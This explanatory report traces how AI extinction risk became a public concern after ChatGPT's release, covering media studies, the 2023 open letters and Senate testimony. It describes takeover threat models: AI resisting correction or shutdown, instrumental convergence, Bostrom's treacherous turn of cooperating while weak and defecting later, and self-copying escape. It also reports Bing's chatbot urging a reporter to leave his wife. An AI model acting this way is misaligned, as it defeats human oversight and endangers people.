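# Public and elite concern about AI extinction risk after ChatGPT: how technology leaders' statements shaped the debate

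## What did people mean by AI extinction risk, and who had warned of it before ChatGPT?

AI extinction risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI), once it becomes more capable than people, kills every human being. Writers have raised the idea since the nineteenth century, and from about 2000 a small community of philosophers, programmers and donors worked on it. The idea reached a mass audience only after 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text in ordinary language. Within months, many technology leaders (the heads and founders of technology companies, and the AI scientists whom general newspapers quote by name) were saying publicly that their technology might kill everyone, and some gave the probability as a percentage.

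### The terms

Extinction risk, the chance that every human being dies, is the narrowest of several terms that people often use interchangeably. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the broader term "existential risk" in 2002 and, in *Existential Risks*, applied it to any outcome that would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential." *Existential risk*, a reference entry on a website for AI safety researchers, gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example. Billions of people could go on living under such a regime, so it would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction.

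Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm short of extinction. Forecasting studies often set the threshold at the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people today. Bostrom calls a world war fought with conventional weapons "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover from it, though he also describes such disasters as extremely horrible.

Superintelligence means a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. AlphaZero, a Google program that taught itself the board game Go in 2017 and surpassed human players within hours, was not superintelligent because it could only play board games. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a machine given the goal "make us smile". It achieves this most fully by paralysing human facial muscles into permanent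 grins, which is not what its makers intended.

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It is a subjective probability, meaning that it expresses how strongly someone believes something rather than a measured frequency. Speakers mean different things by "doom" and have different time spans in mind. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists several readings, including that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and that we die shortly after somebody builds a superintelligence, assuming somebody does. A person could consistently answer 1% to the ten-year question and 50% to the one about superintelligence.

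### The argument and the doubt

The basic argument is that a machine that outthought us would put us in the position gorillas are in now. Humans run the planet because of their brains, since many animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on us than on them. If the machine's goals differed from ours, it would have a reason to resist correction, because it could not achieve those goals if its makers switched it off or reprogrammed it. It would also be better at resisting than we would be at correcting it. The argument requires only that the machine have somewhat wrong goals and enough ability to pursue them against opposition, not that it hate anyone. On this view, we might get one try at setting the goals.

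Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who led AI research at Facebook for years, disputes the argument that intelligence would make a machine dangerous. He argues that humans got their drive to dominate by evolving as a social species, and that intelligence alone does not produce it. In his view, a machine would not want to rule, or even to go on existing, unless somebody built that desire in. Defenders of the argument reply that the danger does not depend on a built-in desire. An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it still exists and has plenty of resources, so a capable machine might seek survival and resources as means to its goal, a tendency they call instrumental convergence. A sceptic can reply that this describes a machine that pursues one goal without limit, and that engineers need not build such a machine. The answer therefore depends heavily on what engineers build,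 and before 2022 nobody had a system capable enough to settle the question by experiment.

### Warnings before 2022

The English novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would in time hold "the real supremacy over the world." Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, expected in 1951 that thinking machines would at some stage take control. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how machines could become so capable. Because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed the cleverest person could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. He found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point, but he issued no call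 to action. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, drew more attention in 2000 with an essay that named superintelligent robots, nanotechnology and engineered plagues as threats to human survival.

At first, AI was not the leading worry even among people who studied extinction professionally. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom listed ways humanity might end suddenly, in rough order of probability. He ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we are living in a computer simulation that gets shut down.

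Twelve years later, Bostrom devoted a whole book, *Superintelligence*, to AI. Its best-known passage describes a factory AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which converts the Earth, and then much of the observable universe, into paperclips. Bostrom explains why limiting the order might not prevent this. Suppose the goal is to make at least one million paperclips. After making them, the machine estimates the probability that it has succeeded. A sensible reasoner would never put this at exactly 100%, since it may have miscounted or its memory may be faulty. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the expected value of stopping equals that probability. Counting again, or building more computers to check the count, raises the probability slightly and so has a higher expected value than stopping. Because the goal includes no penalty for building more computers, the machine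 never stops.

The conclusion depends on a machine that maximises expected success and has no other aim to restrain it. Bostrom concedes that a special kind of motivation, or a penalty for large side effects, could change the result. He claims only that it is much easier to believe one has found a solution than to find one.

His other influential idea, the "treacherous turn", is that an AI may behave well while it is too weak to resist its makers, whatever its goals are, because good behaviour keeps it running and earns it trust, and then stop once it is strong enough. Bostrom imagines decades in which smarter systems prove safer (self-driving cars crash less, military robots kill fewer bystanders) and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI, until a system arrives that is strong enough to stop cooperating. If he is right, good test results are weaker evidence of safety than they seem,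 because a safe machine and a dangerous one that is still cooperating would pass the same tests, which also makes his own position hard to check from outside.

Bostrom's claims in the book were more cautious than its reputation suggests. He wrote that superintelligence seemed "somewhat likely" to arrive within the century, but that nobody knew for sure. He did not claim that a breakthrough was close, and he told readers that many of his points were "probably wrong."

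It still became a *New York Times* bestseller. Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes." Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also recommended it. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) reports that Gates told an audience in China that he could not understand people who saw no problem. The physicist Stephen Hawking had argued in a newspaper article in spring 2014 that no law of physics stops matter from computing better than a human brain. That December, he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

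In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a much milder open letter on AI research priorities. It praised AI's great potential and called for more research into making it robust and beneficial. The letter did not mention extinction, so even researchers who thought warnings of extinction were absurd could sincerely sign it.

Sam Altman, who then ran the startup funder Y Combinator and had not yet co-founded OpenAI, was blunter. Altman (2015), in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He thought some other disasters were more certain to happen, such as an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before it kills. But he thought a virus was unlikely to kill everyone, while a superhuman machine could. This is the difference between catastrophic and extinction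 risk, though he did not use those terms. In his account, the machine would not have to be evil. It might simply need resources that humans were using, and clear humans away as people wash bacteria off their hands, without ill will.

Altman praised Bostrom's book but also gave reasons of his own. Developers usually give a program something to optimise, and he had learned as a student in an AI laboratory at Stanford that programs often do so in ways nobody predicted. Survival would help a program reach many such targets. He did not commit himself on timing, saying that progress might look slow and then "go vertical", or might be so gradual that people barely noticed. He gave no probability in the post. A few months later, he said at a conference that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety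 Research'* (Galef, 2015) records this remark and his statement that he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research if he were president. The line about great companies sounds like a joke, but the funding statement is harder to read as one.

The most widely cited number from before ChatGPT came from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about one in ten over the next hundred years, higher than for any other danger he considered. Because this is an estimate of existential risk, it includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them. Whether or not such a figure is reliable, Ord took it as a reason for "due caution" and did not want the world to give up AI.

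### The early audience, and where p(doom) came from

Few people discussed AI extinction risk before it was news, and many of them knew each other. In the 1990s they met on an email list run by the Extropy Institute, a Californian group of libertarian technology enthusiasts who hoped to abolish death and welcomed superintelligence as a way to do it. Bostrom joined the discussion in 1996. In the following decade, much of the conversation moved to rationalist forums, above all LessWrong, a website for people who want to reason better. Its best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to *Other Existential Risks*, a 2010 LessWrong post, the institute argued to donors that no other gift would reduce existential risk as cheaply.

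That way of talking suited effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find where a donation or a career does the most good. Their interest brought in a little money. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a survey by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, found that Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each had about $1 million a year. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for grants to researchers, about five times their combined annual budgets.

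People in these circles routinely estimated probabilities because doing so helped them decide what to work on. In an online exchange with the novelist Greg Egan, Yudkowsky put the odds that badly made AI would wipe us out at "easily larger than 10%." He added that if anyone could show him the figure was under 1%, he would drop AI and turn to other neglected dangers such as nanotechnology. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, put the risk at between 5% and 50% when he took questions on LessWrong in 2011.

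The earliest reported use of the term p(doom) is a LessWrong comment of 25 May 2009 by Tim Tyler, a programmer. Tyler was a sceptic writing about the end of the world in general. He wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom) when the world had not ended in thousands of years, and suggested that they liked to play the hero or that doom sold well. He noted that the astronomer Martin Rees had got attention by mentioning a probability of 0.5 in a book. Other commenters objected that survival so far proves little, because nobody is around to observe a world that has ended, and that plausible means of destruction now existed. The term stayed an in-joke among rationalists and AI researchers until the press picked it up in 2023.

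### Why the press treated it as a curiosity

A few articles cannot represent all the coverage, but those from 2014 and 2015 share a tone. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, opened with a superintelligence that "just wants more paper clips." Noema titled its interview with Bostrom *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, although his book disclaimed any precise forecast. Khatchadourian wrote a long and serious profile of Bostrom for the *New Yorker*, but still called the book "curious" and mentioned his vegetable smoothies and nicotine gum.

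Reporters had decent reasons to be wary of the argument. People who built AI mostly told them the worry was silly. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and another leading researcher compared the fear to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Jaron Lanier, a researcher at Microsoft, told Khatchadourian that it was really a religion. Some of the argument's proponents also expected to live for ever, and it had developed on blogs and email lists rather than in the peer-reviewed journals that science reporters normally consult.

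Several op-ed writers went further and tried to debunk Bostrom by pointing out how limited the AI systems of the time were. This missed his argument. He had said that people should start early on the problem of controlling later systems because it might take a long time to solve, and he had never said the systems of 2014 were dangerous. But the limitations were real and visible to readers. In 2015, as Khatchadourian noted, AI could barely guide a robot through opening a door.

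## What did the release of ChatGPT change in the attention paid to AI risk?

The release of ChatGPT increased news coverage of AI five- or sixfold within six months. Coverage of AI's harms grew even faster, because a larger share of articles mentioned them. But as far as anyone has measured, the share of coverage that mentioned extinction stayed small, so people read about extinction more often mainly because they read about AI more often.

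### Attention to AI

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reports that 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites published an average of 132 articles a month mentioning AI in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and 842 a month in the six months after. That is a little over a sixfold rise, though the paper's abstract calls it tenfold. The researchers found the articles through Google Search, which may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the increase. Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, used a media database instead and found a similar increase, from 273 headlines about AI in ten European and American newspapers in the six months before the launch to 1,409 in the six months after.

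American newspapers had already been writing more about AI since about 2009. After ChatGPT's release, outlets that had mostly ignored the subject took it up, so even people who never read technology news could hardly avoid it. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles that Ryazanov and colleagues collected date from before the release, and coverage on the five Indian sites in their sample grew about tenfold.

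A Google Trends chart published by Ryazanov and colleagues shows that searches for "AI" also climbed steeply straight after the launch. The chart can't support their claim that the increase was several orders of magnitude, because Google Trends only gives searches relative to their peak, on a scale from 0 to 100. It also doesn't show why people searched, and many presumably just wanted to find the chatbot.

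### Attention to its harms

Harms were a large part of AI coverage before ChatGPT. The media researcher Nguyen found that 47% of articles centred on AI explicitly addressed risks such as surveillance, cybercrime and biased data (cited in Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024, *Setting the AI Agenda*).

Ryazanov and colleagues compared coverage before and after the launch using software that labels each sentence mentioning AI with the kind of situation it describes, such as a warning or an attack. The share of articles with at least one danger label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Because total coverage also grew, the number of these articles rose from about 50 a month to about 377.

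Two coders then read 400 of the sentences with danger labels. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two thirds of those from after it. In the other pre-launch sentences, AI was neutral or helped against some other danger. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. The share of sentences about vague threats from AI in general also roughly doubled, to around 30%.

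Sanguinetti and Palomo tried to measure a subtler quality of headlines, which they call AI anxiety. Their index scores each headline on nine features that make AI look like an independent creature instead of a product somebody built. For example, a headline scores higher if AI is the grammatical subject and does something human, if it is phrased as a question or refers to the future, or if it names few real people and places. They combined the nine features into a score from 0 to 10 using principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding features that vary together.

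After the launch, the index rose by 10.59% across all ten papers, but it fell by 6.82% in the five national papers and rose by 61.41% in the five regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that regional newsrooms rushed into a subject they had not followed before. That may be right, but part of the regional rise probably comes from a change in each paper's share of the headlines. *La Voz de Galicia*, a Spanish regional paper, had the lowest score of all ten. By the study's counts, it supplied about three quarters of the regional headlines before the launch and only about a third afterwards, when the other regional papers caught up, so the regional average would probably have risen even if no paper had changed its style.

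The index also measures fear of extinction poorly. Only one of its nine features concerns what AI might do to us, and that feature covers job loss and disinformation as well as machines escaping human control. Another feature is how easy the headline is to read, so a newspaper would look more anxious just by writing plainer headlines.

### Attention to extinction

None of these researchers tracked extinction by itself, so the evidence is indirect. The closest before-and-after measure is Ryazanov and colleagues' count of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a system that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can. They found 15 such articles before the launch and 100 after it, about 1.9% of all AI articles in each period. This is a rough proxy, because an article can discuss AGI without mentioning extinction, or the other way round. Their sample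 also ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the release of the extinction statement, a one-sentence warning signed by hundreds of researchers and industry leaders. It therefore misses nearly all the coverage of that year's most explicit warning.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and found 16,312 that reported some negative effect of AI. Of these, 7.24% mentioned existential risks and 50.6% mentioned societal risks, mainly economic harm and deception. The articles mentioning existential risks, about 1,180 in total, made up under 3% of all the AI articles collected. Right-leaning outlets raised existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%).

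These figures are approximate, because an AI model did the sorting and often disagreed with the human coders about categories. The existential category is also broad and includes loss of control and wars started by AI as well as human extinction. Because Allaham and colleagues pooled all 34 months, we cannot tell from their figures whether the share rose. Still, existential risk appears to have been a minor theme, even though the period included the extinction statement and its aftermath.

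Bruinsma and colleagues read 74 opinion pieces about AI that leading Swedish newspapers had published by October 2023. Eleven made long-term risk, meaning hypothetical or existential danger, part of their core argument, 31 did so with short-term risk, and 32 did so with neither. Both kinds of warning became more common after ChatGPT's launch, but short-term warnings increased more. The sample is small enough that one author could affect the trend, and one mathematician wrote four of the eleven long-term pieces. No computer scientist wrote any of them.

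### Parliaments and Congress

Legislators also talked more about AI, though the increase was smaller than in the press. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, counted 1,247 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023.

The House of Commons held its first general debate on AI on 29 June 2023. Matt Warman, the Conservative MP who opened it, found it "extraordinary" that there had not been one before, according to the transcript in Streetguide's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The House of Lords had scheduled a debate on advanced AI and its risks for 24 July, according to a House of Lords Library briefing (2023). The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* counts 501 speeches between December 2022 and April 2024, in 40 British parliamentary sessions with AI in the title.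 Data protection and healthcare remained prominent subjects after ChatGPT's launch.

In *Congress is finally taking AI seriously*, Hodge (2023) counted 11 AI bills by June 2023, on subjects from election adverts to mental health apps for teenagers. That month the Senate began a series of three closed-door briefings on AI. But a writer at IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, points out that dozens of relevant proposals were already before Congress when the press decided Congress was behind on AI.

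Explicit talk of extinction reached both the British Parliament and the US Congress. In a debate republished on the website Parallel Parliament, an MP quoted the extinction statement to colleagues and added, "That is not scaremongering." *What Washington Says About AGI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that roughly 20 of the 535 members of Congress take AGI seriously. Its author used AI models to find and score the members' public statements, and admits that the method is rough. Some of those 20, including Rick Crawford, a Republican from Arkansas, do not discuss extinction.

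### Why a product launch had this effect

The simplest explanation for why ChatGPT's release helped people who warned about extinction is that it let anyone type a question and get a sensible answer in seconds. ChatGPT itself was no threat to anyone's survival, but using it made a much more capable machine easier to imagine. Previously, readers had to take Bostrom's or Altman's word that machines might one day rival us. ChatGPT reached about 100 million monthly users in two months.

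There is decent evidence that access mattered more than the underlying technology. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that OpenAI had finished its stronger model, GPT-4, in the summer of 2022, so the more impressive system existed for months while the public paid little attention. There is less evidence that using chatbots led people to worry about extinction. If fluent chatbots had made journalists think of AI as a kind of person, we might expect them to write more often that AI thinks or speaks. The share of sentences about AI that did so fell from 3.22% to 2.33%, partly because a craze for headlines about what "AI thinks" celebrities will look like in old age had inflated the earlier figure.

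When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, people could see how fast the technology was improving. OpenAI said the new model scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored around the bottom tenth. Someone who had used both could wonder how capable later models would be. Officials did some of this reasoning. The same witness explained the timing of Britain's AI summit partly by the powerful systems already on sale and partly by the stronger ones expected in 2024. There is less evidence that the wider public reasoned this way. Coverage of generative AI tends to spike around major releases, but that need not mean people were thinking about where the progress would lead.

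ChatGPT also set off a commercial race. The *New York Times* reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had issued a "code red" over the threat to its search business, and in February 2023 both Google and Microsoft announced chatbots. The race made the extinction argument more pressing, because a company that thinks its business is in danger has less reason to wait for safety work. A Swedish opinion piece of 18 February 2023 linked the race to this risk, accusing the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette and arguing that ChatGPT was a small step from AGI. The piece appeared before GPT-4 and that spring's open letters.

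In a long conversation that the reporter Kevin Roose published in the *New York Times* that February, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft plainly had not intended this, so it was a small, embarrassing failure of alignment that anyone could understand. The IDDP writer, who had spent three years in Congress, had seen technology journalism catch lawmakers' attention before but says that "this was different." This is only one person's recollection, but the writer was well placed to notice.

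Reporters' need for authorities to quote is the explanation with the best statistical support. Nobody can test a claim about a future AI system by trying out a current one, so reporters writing about extinction have to quote somebody. In the sentences that Ryazanov and colleagues analysed, the share of labels for someone making a statement rose from about 2.5% to 3.5% after ChatGPT's launch, and the share for leaders, such as chief executives and heads of government, rose from about 0.6% to 1.1%. *Forbes*, *Fortune* and *Business Insider*, which regularly cover executives, also provided nearly a quarter of the articles in the American part of the sample in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which covers articles on AI's negative effects.

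*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) found that participants in a series of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. This reliance on prominent insiders predates ChatGPT, but the release gave experts a far larger audience. Neri and Cozman had already argued in 2019 that experts' public statements can amplify awareness of existential risk even though few actual incidents lie behind it, as summarised in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2025).

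### Which event changed people's minds?

The launch, the Bing episode, GPT-4 and the pause letter, which asked for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, all fell within four months, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the change in attention. Microsoft later confirmed that its chatbot had been running on GPT-4, so the Bing episode and the arrival of GPT-4 were partly the same event. A study that compares the six months before the launch with the six months after cannot separate the effects of these events, and Ryazanov and colleagues say that they cannot establish causes.

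Monthly figures show only a little about what the release changed. The number of headlines in the ten newspapers Sanguinetti and Palomo studied grew every month, from 44 in November to 446 in May, without one obvious turning point. The study's anxiety index started to decline in March, when GPT-4 and the pause letter came out, although it should have risen if those two events had made headlines more fearful. The months before the launch are also a poor baseline, because image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney had made news that summer.

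Insiders' own accounts are more direct evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He had come to suspect that digital systems could learn better than brains, partly because many copies of one model can pool what each has learned. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest prize with Hinton and LeCun, told a Senate hearing that July that researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but he now believed it might come within years or decades. In 2015 reporters could say that most people who built AI found the worry silly. By the summer of 2023, two of the field's three most famous researchers disagreed, though LeCun had not changed his mind.

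Less famous researchers' forecasts also shifted. In surveys that Katja Grace and colleagues ran, AI researchers in mid-2022 gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In autumn 2023, a larger group put the date at 2047. That is a big shift for little more than a year, but the launch of ChatGPT, the Bing episode, the release of GPT-4 and the open letters all came between the two surveys.

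## What did the public warnings of spring 2023 say, and who signed them?

Six warnings between January and May 2023 brought AI extinction risk into the general news. Two were open letters. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the first, the pause letter, and no laboratory is known to have paused. They did sign the second, a single sentence that did not ask them to do anything specific.

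### "Lights out for all of us"

On 12 January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Altman spoke at a venture capital event in San Francisco. An audience member asked for his best and worst cases for AI. He said the good case was so good that anyone describing it would sound crazy, and the bad case was "lights out for all of us."

The rest of his answer is in StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)* (2023), a machine-made transcript dated a week after the event. In the short term, Altman worried more about somebody accidentally misusing a very powerful system than about an AI that "wakes up and decides to be evil." He said the importance of safety and alignment work was impossible to overstate, and he wanted to see much more of it. But he thought that making AI safer and making it more capable were "almost the same thing", so his answer did not imply that OpenAI should slow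 down.

Bove (2023) reported the remark two weeks later in the business magazine *Fortune*, in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT*. He edited the wording slightly and left out Altman's mention of accidental misuse and his call for more safety work. He also wrote that Altman considered the technology's future "a toss-up". Taken literally, that means a 50% chance, but Altman had given no odds, and a person can describe a worst case vividly while thinking it very unlikely.

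### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was dated 22 March, eight days after the release of GPT-4, but the press did not report it until 29 March. Its signatories warned that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose "profound risks to society and humanity". They accused AI laboratories of an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that nobody, not even their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control".

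The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to agree on safety rules. The letter also called on governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one.

Like the Institute's letter of 2015, this one did not contain the word "extinction". The closest passage was a rhetorical question about whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Other questions concerned propaganda and the automation of jobs. Because someone who cared only about propaganda could sign in good conscience, we can't read every signature as a statement about human survival.

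Two days after the press reports, the Future of Life Institute wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that it wanted neither a ban on all AI research nor the withdrawal of products already on sale. It also described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4", whereas the letter's wording was "more powerful". The two tests differ because a smaller model can outperform a larger one if its makers train it better. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so outsiders could not have applied the size test.

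More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by the time of the first reports. Fortune (2023) led with Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, neither of whom is an AI researcher. It also named the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Bengio signed, as did Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. According to Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs*, some DeepMind engineers also signed, so they were asking their own employer to stop.

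### Yudkowsky asks for more

Yudkowsky (2023) published his response, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, in *Time* on the same day as the first news reports. He wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but he had refused to sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He was worried about what would happen once machines became smarter than people, and he thought the letter's phrase "human-competitive" missed this.

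Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. He thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to stop those runs. He wrote that "everyone will die" if we went ahead.

His main reason was that nobody would get a second attempt. Engineers usually learn from failures, so when a bridge falls down, they build the next one stronger. If the first machine smarter than us kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn from it. The TIME article adds that if we held work on artificial general intelligence to the engineering standards of an ordinary road bridge, "the entire field would be shut down tomorrow."

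Altman had argued nearly the opposite in January. He wanted to release weak, imperfect systems early so that society could adjust to them, instead of releasing a very powerful one all at once. The disagreement is largely about whether experience with weak systems prepares us for strong ones. Bostrom's treacherous turn is a reason to think it doesn't. Altman's approach makes more sense if systems improve gradually and their faults show up early.

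Within days, a reporter raised the article at a White House press briefing. The article supported bombing data centres if necessary, which made the call for a six-month pause look moderate.

### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Hinton had resigned from Google. He had signed neither the pause letter nor another letter by AI scientists published that spring. *'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* (Metz, 2023) reports that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. Hinton thought this gave the wrong impression, and wrote on Twitter the same day that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", which in his view had "acted very responsibly."

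Hinton told the newspaper that companies should not scale up their systems further until they understood whether they could control them, which sounds much like the pause letter. But when CNN asked him later in May why he had not signed it, he said that if people in America stopped, people in China wouldn't. The two positions are compatible, since he could think that stopping was wise but wouldn't happen. Together, they included no obvious request for a government or company to act on.

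The first reports of Hinton's resignation were not mainly about extinction either. Fortune (2023) led with his regret about his life's work and his fear that "bad actors" would use AI for "bad things". Hinton also worried about machines escaping human control, which is a different danger from deliberate misuse. The German broadcaster DW reported his resignation alongside the pause letter, so readers could easily have assumed he supported it. He became more explicit as the month went on, telling the *Washington Post* that superintelligence might be only 20 years away and that this was "not science fiction".

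### How the talk in the Senate turned to jobs

Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May, beside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor and well-known critic of current AI. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's Democratic chair, opened the hearing by playing a fake recording of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, asked whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Altman chose the printing press in his opening statement.

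Blumenthal then read out the line from Altman's 2015 blog post that called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he immediately suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs." Blumenthal said job losses were his own biggest nightmare, and asked Altman what his was and whether he shared the concern about jobs.

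That reading doesn't fit the post, in which Altman had imagined a machine getting rid of people, not just taking their jobs, because it needed the resources they were using. Altman didn't correct the senator or say what his nightmare was. He answered only the second question, saying that he expected a significant effect on jobs but thought the new ones would be better. He also advised everyone to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature".

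Montgomery also talked about jobs, and Marcus did too at first. Then Marcus said he wasn't sure he was allowed to bring this up, but he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and Altman had "never told us what his worst fear actually is." Marcus was an unlikely person to press the point, because minutes earlier he had told the senators that artificial general intelligence was not close and might be 50 years away.

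Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong "it can go quite wrong". Hawley then began asking about elections. In a few minutes, the discussion had moved from a threat to humanity's existence to a threat to employment and then to "significant harm", a phrase broad enough to include harms far short of extinction, such as a bad recession.

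The record doesn't show why Altman answered this way. He may have been answering the part of the question that Blumenthal had emphasized, and he had already said in January that accidental misuse worried him more in the short term. He did not take back the 2015 sentence. But he was under oath and speaking for a company, and the senator had offered him a much more comfortable subject.

Altman's proposals later in the hearing implied a greater danger than the fears he had described. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to "kill all of us", and to say what rules they would make. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable systems, independent audits, and safety tests aimed at Kennedy's scenario, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild." That test would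 make little sense if the worst outcome were unemployment. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that existing models did not need licensing, but that he wanted it as developers approached artificial general intelligence.

Listeners could easily miss this. CNN (2023) reported that Altman and Montgomery expected AI to eliminate some jobs and create others. The summary from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), leads with election integrity and company liability.

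### The extinction statement

On 30 May, two weeks after the Senate hearing, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a statement of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Altman signed it, though he had avoided the word "extinction" at the hearing.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains in a short preamble that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share that concern. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and also knows that everybody else knows it. A researcher who worried privately in 2015, when colleagues were comparing such fears to overpopulation on Mars, had good reason to keep quiet. Once Hinton and hundreds of others had signed in public, that researcher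 could speak with less risk of ridicule, even if no government acted on the statement.

Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, counted over 300 signatories on the first day. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Hinton, Bengio and Bill Gates, along with a serving member of Congress and professors at Chinese universities. The Center for AI Safety lists each person under either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures", with Altman in the second group. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that leaders from Meta, Facebook's owner and LeCun's employer, had not signed.

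Some of the first reports were sceptical. The Los Angeles Times (2023) noted that experts had come together "again", two months after the pause letter, and asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

### Why rivals could sign the second letter

The pause letter is about 600 words long, and everyone who signed it had to accept that the race was out of control, that GPT-4 was a sensible place to stop, that six months would help and that a pause was worth demanding. If 80% of experts accepted each of these four claims, and accepting one made a person no likelier to accept another, only about 41% would accept all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Real opinions are not independent, but each added claim still gives some people a reason not to sign. Hinton stayed off the letter because he thought a pause was unrealistic, and Yudkowsky because he thought six months was too short.

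David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had proposed a one-sentence statement to get broader agreement than a longer letter could. Hinton, who had declined to sign the pause letter, signed the statement. Bengio, Russell and Mostaque signed both. Musk, the best-known supporter of the pause, is not among the leading names on the Center's page.

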